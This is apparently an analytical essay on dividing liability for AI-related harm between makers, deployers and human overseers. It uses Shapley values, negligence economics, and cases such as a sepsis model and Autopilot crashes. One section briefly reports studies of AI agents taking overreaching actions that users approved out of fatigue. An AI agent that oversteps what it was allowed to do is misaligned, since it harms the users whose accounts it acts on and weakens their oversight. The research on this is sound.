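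When a hospital supplies the AI tool, its contract with the maker may decide who finally pays for harm to a patient. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts for health records software that protected the maker from liability even when its product had contributed to the harm. The makers reasoned that clinicians, as trained professionals, should notice a computer's mistakes. In 2024, the legal scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals to bargain for better terms when they buy AI tools. These contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many hospitals have succeeded.

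Professional bodies disagree about who should be responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for harm when they use AI. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, holds that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for those systems' misdiagnoses. It also holds that anyone who forces clinicians to use an AI system, in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks, should be liable. That last principle is sensible for deployers, but it would not cover a hospital that leaves the tool optional and gives doctors too little time to work without it.

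### Dividing one missed diagnosis

A made-up case shows how much these choices can change each party's share of responsibility. A maker sells a hospital a sepsis model that scores many sick patients too low. The hospital sets a bad threshold and has too few staff to answer the alerts. A doctor closes an alert without opening the patient's chart, and the patient is harmed. The table gives the number of missed cases per 100 patients with sepsis for each combination of careless parties.

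| Who is careless | Missed cases | Avoidable missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Maker | 16 | 6 |
| Hospital | 22 | 12 |
| Doctor | 28 | 18 |
| Maker and hospital | 46 | 36 |
| Maker and doctor | 34 | 24 |
| Hospital and doctor | 40 | 30 |
| All three | 70 | 60 |

Each party comes first in a third of the possible orders, last in a third, and second after each of the other two in a sixth, so the doctor's Shapley share is

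$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{3}(18) + \tfrac{1}{6}(24 - 6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30 - 12) + \tfrac{1}{3}(60 - 36) = 20.$$

The same calculation gives the maker 17 and the hospital 23. The next table compares this result with other rules and with some changes to the facts.

| Rule or change | Maker | Hospital | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 17 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| In proportion to harm done alone | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
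| In proportion to but-for harm | 20 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Average participation | 13.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 18 |
| Shapley value, if any competent doctor would have closed the alert | 27 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, if the hospital employs the doctor | 17 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if the hospital must also reimburse the maker | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the fifth row, a competent doctor checks alerts properly unless the maker and the hospital are both careless. If both are, the flood of bad alerts makes anyone stop checking. The other two then caused the doctor's lapse, so they divide all 60 units between them. Trials of automation bias matter most here, because evidence about what competent clinicians do with the same screen and workload could reduce the doctor's share from 20 to zero, a bigger change than switching between the Shapley value and either proportional rule.

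A court that required proof of causation on the balance of probabilities could reach a very different result. If care never causes missed cases of its own, a careful doctor would have prevented 24 of the 70 missed cases (34%), a careful maker 43%, and a careful hospital 51%. A patient whose only evidence was these statistics could therefore recover the whole loss from the hospital, but would recover nothing from the doctor or the maker. If a careful hospital would have prevented two fewer cases, the patient would recover nothing from anyone, even though all three were careless and most of the missed cases were avoidable.

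Leaving the hospital out also changes the analysis. If a court treats the threshold and the staffing as fixed and examines only the maker and the doctor, the Shapley value assigns 27 avoidable misses to the maker and 21 to the doctor, and the remaining 12 count as bad luck. The maker loses most from this omission, so it has a good reason to bring the hospital into the case, unless a contract already makes the hospital pay.

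### Does liability push clinicians to agree with the machine?

Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both studies of radiologists, thinks it does. He argues that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, because if they are wrong, "this will be used against you". They may therefore order another scan for a patient they believe is healthy. The scan causes the patient anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares its cost.

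The experiments support this mainly for positive findings. Juries are much angrier at a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag than at one who makes the same mistake without AI. A radiologist who accepts a false flag orders a scan that turns out clear, and patients seldom sue over that. If one flag in 20 is right, the legally cautious course is to follow up all 20. That may be good for patients with a suspected brain bleed, where a delay can kill, but bad for those with a faint lung spot that leads to a biopsy.

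When the AI finds nothing, the pressure is weaker and in the opposite direction. Jurors were slightly more lenient towards a radiologist who missed a bleed together with the AI than towards one who missed it alone, and much more lenient if they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A radiologist who doubts the AI's all-clear therefore has a little less legal reason to act on that doubt. This is worrying because patients most need a second opinion when the AI has missed something.

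The opposing view is that the clinician's own judgement is the safeguard, so the law should hold clinicians responsible for using it. If doctors could escape liability by following the AI, they would have less reason to check its advice. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation stopped most dangerous doses. Jurors also seem to value independent judgement, since they were more lenient towards the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. On this evidence, doctors can reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI by assessing the case before they see its advice.

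That defence works only for clinicians who have the time and information to form their own judgement. A radiologist with time for two readings has both, but a doctor with 30 sepsis alerts and a full ward has neither. Threatening that doctor with liability is unlikely to make them check more carefully. It may lead them to order more blood tests and antibiotics, because ordering these is quicker than doing a proper examination and easier to defend afterwards.

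## Which rule would lead designers to build oversight that works?

Liability may do more good when it falls on the company that designed a doctor's alerts, because that company can improve them. Economists judge a rule for dividing responsibility by whether each party, knowing what it would have to pay, would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, tested several rules in this way. Suppose care costs each party 30 in the variant where either lapse is enough to cause the full 90 units of avoidable harm. Care is then worth its cost, because two careful parties spend 60 to prevent 90. The table shows each party's combined spending on care and damages. A careful party owes no damages.

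| Conduct | But-for test (maker / overseer) | Shapley value (maker / overseer) |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Only the maker careless | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 |
| Only the overseer careless | 30 / 90 | 30 / 90 |
| Both careless | 0 / 0 | 45 / 45 |

Under the but-for test, a party that expects the other to be careless can save 30 by being careless too. Neither then owes anything, and the victim bears the full loss of 90. Under the Shapley value, two careless parties would owe 45 each, so spending 30 on care is cheaper whatever the other party does.

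Economists long thought that the but-for test did no harm in such cases. Shavell (1980) had shown in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability* that mutual care is always stable under the test, since a party that expects the other to be careful would lose 90 by being careless. Lando and Schweizer agree, but show that mutual carelessness can also be stable, and that both parties are better off in it. They find that this can happen only when the harms that each party could have prevented add up to less than the total avoidable harm. In the basic case they add up to 150, more than the total of 90, so the but-for test gives both parties enough reason to take care.

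The Shapley value works because it always charges the parties for the whole avoidable harm. Suppose that in some stable outcome, party $i$ spends $c_i$ on care and owes $d_i$ in damages. It could have spent $c_i^*$ on proper care and owed nothing, so it must be paying no more than that. Adding up over the parties gives

$$\sum_i c_i + \sum_i d_i \le \sum_i c_i^*.$$

If the damages cover all the avoidable harm, the left side is at least the total cost of the outcome to everyone, including the victim. The right side is the lowest total anyone could achieve, so the outcome must be the best one.

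The NESS test passes for the same reason: it always makes at least one party liable for each avoidable injury. Lando and Schweizer still prefer the Shapley value, partly because of an odd case that can be adapted to AI as follows. Software recommends a lethal drug, and the nurse forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets worse without treatment. The NESS test makes the nurse pay for the setback, even though the lapse saved the patient's life, whereas the Shapley value makes the software's side pay.

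Courts have not applied the but-for test consistently to overlapping lapses. Lando and Schweizer cite a 1928 Alabama case in which a driver in a leased car with defective brakes hit a pedestrian. The driver never tried to brake, so the court held that the leasing company was not a cause. A carmaker whose override didn't work could use the same argument whenever the driver never tried the override.

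The legal scholar Shahar Dillbary argues in *Causation Actually* (2016) that widening causation beyond the but-for test leads people to take less care. One worry is that splitting liability among several parties weakens each one's reason to take care. If four parties had each been careless in the example, each would owe only 22.5 and would rather pay that than spend 30 on care. But care wouldn't be worth its cost in that case, because the four parties would spend 120 to prevent 90 in harm.

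### Designers move first

Lando and Schweizer assume that neither party knows what the other has chosen. But a maker finishes its design before the overseer starts work, and an experienced overseer may know how bad the design is. That makes the but-for test worse. If the maker has been careless, the overseer has no reason to spend 30 on care that can't prevent anything. The maker can foresee this, and that the overseer's lapse will excuse its own. Carelessness then costs the maker nothing and care costs it 30, so mutual carelessness becomes the outcome to expect rather than just a possible one.

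Lando and Schweizer suggest holding the party that acted first liable in such cases and judging the second by the situation it found, though they do not analyse these cases in depth. In the example, the overseer found a design that would do harm regardless, so the overseer is not at fault and the maker owes 90.

### What share makes a better interface worth building?

In these examples, a party that takes care owes nothing, so a court must be able to tell who took care. A camera can show that a driver was watching a film, but hardly anything can show whether a radiologist was concentrating. If the court can observe only the loss, it can only divide that loss between the parties.

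Suppose a better interface would cost the maker 20 units and reduce the expected loss by 50, and buyers would not pay extra for it. A maker that bears a share $s$ of the loss saves $50s$ by building the interface, so it needs a share of at least 40% to recover the cost. At 33%, the share the jury gave Tesla in Benavides, the maker would save only 16.5 and would not build the interface. Suppose also that the overseer's vigilance prevents another 10 units of loss.

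| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better interface | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Vigilance, if the job is easy | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Vigilance, if the job is tiring | 7 | 10 | 70% |

If the job is easy, any division that gives the maker between 40% and 50% of the loss motivates both parties. If it is tiring, the shares they need add up to 110%, so no division can motivate both. With 33% for the maker and 67% for the overseer, neither would act, because the maker would spend 20 to save 16.5 and the overseer would spend 7 to save 6.7.

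The maker also influences how tiring the overseer's job is. If the better interface reduced the effort of vigilance from 7 to 5, then under a 45/55 split the maker would build it to save 22.5, and the overseer would then find vigilance worthwhile. The interface has to come first, because no share below 70% would make the overseer vigilant with the old one.

The conflict in the tiring job is an instance of a general theorem. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works, only what the team produces. He proved that if the members divide everything they produce, no division can make all of them work as hard as they should.

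*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains the proof. At the best level of effort, slacking off slightly saves a member about as much as it costs the team. To deter slacking that lowers output by a dollar, the member responsible must therefore lose about a dollar. Since nobody knows who slacked, every member must lose a dollar, so a team of $n$ must lose $n$ dollars in total, but the team has only one dollar less to divide. With harm, each extra dollar of loss would have to cost every party a dollar, but shares that add up to the loss can rise by only one dollar in total.

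Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to the easy job because vigilance there is all or nothing, and the effort it takes is only half as large as the loss it prevents. The theorem applies when people can adjust their effort in small steps, as a tired reviewer can.

### Ways to motivate both

One remedy is to set standards of care that a court can check. American judges often use a test named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The interface (20 against 50) and vigilance in the tiring job (7 against 10) both cost less than the harm they would prevent. A careless maker therefore owes 50 and a careless overseer owes 10, so both take care. In Obidzinski and Oytana's (2022) model of people working with algorithms, a negligence rule also generally gives the best possible result when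 courts can use it.

That condition is easier to meet for companies than for people. A court can check whether a maker tested its alerts on tired users, or how many nurses a hospital put on a shift. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, warns that the cost of precautions is hard to define for AI systems because they fail unpredictably and often at scale. Still, estimating the cost of a usability test is much easier than proving what a reviewer was thinking about for eight seconds.

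Another remedy is to charge the parties more in total than the loss. In the tiring job, the maker could pay 40% of the loss and the overseer 70%, with the extra 10% going to the state. Border's notes describe an equivalent for teams, in which each member gets a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise, and no member gets the money left over. Punitive damages, like those against Tesla in Benavides, can have a similar effect, but juries award them too rarely and unpredictably for a designer to plan around them.

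A contract could also set a penalty above the loss. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, starts from the problem that buyers can't tell from a system's output whether anyone is able to oversee it, and that this ability decays when the system is good. A provider could prove that its oversight works by promising to pay a multiple of any loss, since a provider with sham oversight could not afford that promise. Courts will enforce a penalty clause only if it protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, that interest exists only if such promises separate good providers from bad ones, and they do so only if courts enforce them. The results could therefore seem to justify whichever choice courts make, whether they enforce these clauses or refuse to.

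### Making the maker pay for what is left

Some accidents happen even when everyone takes care. To cover these, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer pays for the rest, even if the product has no defect. The rule covers only machines that a person has some control over.

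In their model, more safety research lowers the expected loss. If a maker spends $r$ on research and expects to pay $A/r$ for accidents, it minimises

$$r + \frac{A}{r},$$

which gives $r = \sqrt{A}$. With $A = 400$, it would spend 20 on research and expect to pay 20 in damages. That is also the best amount for society, because the maker bears the whole cost of the accidents that research can prevent. Careful operators, who pay nothing, may use the machine too much, but the maker can correct this by charging for each mile or operation.

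The proposal has a serious gap when applied to oversight, because a maker that pays nothing when the operator was careless has little reason to make carelessness less likely. If 40 of the 50 units of loss that the better interface would prevent come from accidents a court would blame on an inattentive overseer, the maker would save only 10 by building it. The problem doesn't arise in the model because operators there always take due care. Guerra and colleagues also assume that research makes human care less useful, which is true of better emergency braking but not of a clearer alert.

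A court could close much of this gap by comparing the operator with competent people in the same conditions. If most of them would have made the same mistake, the maker would pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the alternative, in which the supervisor who approves the last step faces liability but the designer of the component that caused the error does not, and so has less reason to improve it.

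### Won't buyers pay for good design?

A maker that owes no damages may still build the better interface if its customers want it. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a company that chooses how accurate to make an AI system and a user who chooses how much effort to put into judging its advice. In their model, if the user understands how accurate the system is, the best rule is to make the user fully liable. A hospital that bore the whole loss would pay up to 50 more for the better interface, so the maker would be willing to spend 20 on it.

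The result changes if users trust the system too much. Suppose the hospital thinks the interface would prevent only 15 units of loss, because it believes the old system hardly ever fails. If the maker bears a share $s$ of the loss, it saves $50s$ in damages and can raise the price by $15(1-s)$. It builds the interface if

$$50s + 15(1-s) \ge 20,$$

which requires a share of at least one seventh, or about 14%. That is much lower than 40%, because the buyer pays for part of the improvement. The less buyers understand about a system's failures, the larger the share the maker needs to bear.

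Obidzinski and Oytana find that more liability for the maker doesn't always help, because it gives users less reason to pay attention, and a more accurate system reduces that reason further. If users overestimate how much extra accuracy would help them, the maker may also spend too much on accuracy. The case for sharing liability is therefore strongest where buyers had little chance of knowing what they were getting, as when hospitals had only Epic's figures for its sepsis model.

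A provider can also weaken the effect of a liability rule by raising its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other companies that build products on it. Making the provider liable gives everyone a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers profits, which leaves less to invest. In one version of the model, the provider passes its whole liability on through higher fees, and investment doesn't change.

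### Warnings about everything

If a rule excuses the maker whenever a person approved the harmful action, the maker has a reason to ask for approval of everything. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If the maker has a person review only the 50 riskiest, which include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is fresh and stops 90% of those eight. If the person must review all 1,000, the reviewer is tired and stops only half of the ten. Reviewing everything therefore lets through five dangerous actions a day instead of about three, but the rule excuses the maker for all five because a person approved them. With selective review, the maker would still be responsible for the two that nobody reviewed.

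| | Asks about 50 actions | Asks about all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 2.8 | 5 |
| Those the reviewer approved | 0.8 | 5 |
| Those the maker answers for | 2 | 0 |

The second version does more harm, and the maker loses nothing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that reviewers have limited attention, so the safest system sends them fewer actions to review than it could.

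People approve many actions that they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the agent asked them about (40%). Letting people write their own permission rules did not help. In the initial sample of 94 people, the 16 who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. The size of the gap is uncertain because so few people wrote rules, but a maker could not easily defend user-written rules as a safeguard.

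Real incidents suggest two reasons why approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

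A click on "approve" is not always a considered decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Approving fewer actions by hand does not always mean watching less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

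A maker can also protect itself by having its system tell people less. Gringras reports in *Defensive AI* that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms but give a doctor the full clinical picture. Hedging reduces the risk of a lawsuit over bad advice, but a patient may never learn that the symptoms are dangerous.

### Handovers, inattention and missing logs

If whoever is in control at the moment of impact is responsible, a maker gains by having its system switch off just before a crash. Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than two seconds before the Key Largo crash, but that doesn't show that Tesla designed it to escape liability, since a system may switch off because it can no longer handle the situation. A good rule would count the system as in control until an ordinary person has had time to take over, so the maker's motive wouldn't matter. Similarly, US crash-reporting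 rules cover crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Overseers may stop watching if makers bear all the liability. In Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model, a user who bears none of the loss makes no effort. That prediction is too pessimistic for drivers, who can die in a crash, and for nurses, who care about their patients. But it may fit an office worker who approves an AI agent's actions on other people's accounts.

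De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, find that as AI improves, the best level of liability for doctors can rise before it falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

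Organisations that use AI may also check too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a deployer pays the full cost of checking its AI system's work, while the resulting tools and safety knowledge benefit everyone. If liability is weak, deployers can stop checking altogether. A deployer that can blame the AI system also has a further reason to replace employees with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest holding companies liable for AI agents as they are for employees, which would remove that reason.

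Guerra and colleagues expect residual liability to improve records, because a maker would install recorders to prove that the operator was careless. But the maker would have much less reason to record its own system's faults. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, describes a related problem called "algorithmic defensive design," in which developers design both the medical advice and the record that courts will later use to judge it. If courts can't tell from the record whether the AI erred or the patient failed to follow advice, a payment that gives the developer a reason to prevent errors also insures the patient against their own carelessness. Regulators may therefore need to decide what a system must record before anyone can divide responsibility fairly.

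### Could liability keep safer systems off the market?

Suppose ordinary cars cause 100 units of expected harm, but drivers pay for only 50 because nobody can prove fault for the rest. A self-driving system that causes 60 units is safer, but if its maker must pay for all 60, its liability costs are 10 units higher than those of ordinary cars, and some buyers will stay with the more dangerous ordinary cars.

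Guerra and colleagues argue that residual liability has the opposite effect, because each machine's price would include the cost of the harm it does, making safer machines cheaper. This holds when two machines compete under the same rule, but not when a machine competes with a human driver whose victims bear part of the cost of accidents. Charging human drivers for all the harm they cause would remove the difference, but it would be a much bigger change to the law.

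### Four axioms for oversight

These problems suggest four axioms for dividing responsibility between overseers, makers and deployers:

1. Nobody bears a share unless they had the power to avert the harm, given the time, information and controls they had.
2. Nobody bears more for conduct that makes the joint result better or leaves it the same.
3. Lapses that competent people predictably make fall on whoever set the conditions for them.
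4. Missing records count against whoever kept them or should have.

The first is stricter than the null-player axiom because it judges an overseer by what a competent person could do, not by what perfect attention could have achieved. The second is performance monotonicity. For the third, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a reason to consider the deployer as well as the maker, because automation bias comes partly from a system's design and partly from workload and organisation, which the deployer controls. The fourth reverses Blackstone consistency for parties that control the evidence.

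| Axiom | Lion Air 610 | Key Largo crash | Missed sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share without power | The pilots' share is small, since two of the three crews who faced the fault crashed | The driver keeps a share, since he could have seen the junction for about 11 seconds | The doctor has no share if any competent doctor would have closed the alert |
| No penalty for doing better | Boeing can't owe more for telling pilots about MCAS | Tesla can't owe more for adding a camera | A doctor who opens some charts can't owe more than one who opens none |
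| Predictable lapses | Boeing answers for slow reactions, which its own test had shown | Unclear | The maker answers for false alarms and the hospital for staffing |
| Missing records | Little effect, since investigators recovered the recorders | Tesla can't benefit from the crash data it failed to hand over | The hospital or maker answers for gaps in the log of alerts |

The second row assumes that each change would have made harm less likely. The Lion Air case shows that power comes in degrees, so the first axiom doesn't fully clear the pilots or determine their share of responsibility.

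The Key Largo crash is the hardest case. Among a million drivers, some will predictably reach for a dropped phone. If the third axiom covers every such lapse, hardly any driver would ever be responsible. If it covers only lapses that most people could not have avoided, Tesla would not be responsible for letting people use Autopilot on a road it wasn't meant for. It seems best to hold McGee responsible for a lapse he could have avoided and Tesla responsible for a design that made such lapses deadly, even if their payments then add up to more than the loss.

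No rule can satisfy efficiency, the null-player axiom and performance monotonicity together, so at least one must be given up. It seems best to give up efficiency for what the parties pay but keep it for what the victim receives. For example, the maker could compensate the victim in full whenever a reasonable design would have prevented the harm. The overseer would separately pay a penalty to the state, or lose a licence, for a lapse that a competent person in the same position would have avoided. If either lapse was enough to cause the harm, the maker would pay as the party that acted first. In the tiring job, the maker would then save the full 50 by building the interface, and a penalty of 10 would make vigilance worth its cost of 7.

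The European Union's new rules come close to the first half of this, since the maker pays the victim first. But the maker can then seek a contribution from the overseer. If it recovered 67% of the loss, it would again bear only 33% and would not build the interface. Requiring the overseer to pay the state instead would prevent that.

A maker that couldn't recover anything from the overseer would gain nothing by proving that the overseer was careless, so it would lose the incentive to keep logs, which Guerra and colleagues count on. The state would have to require the logs and collect them soon after an accident, as aviation investigators do with flight recorders.
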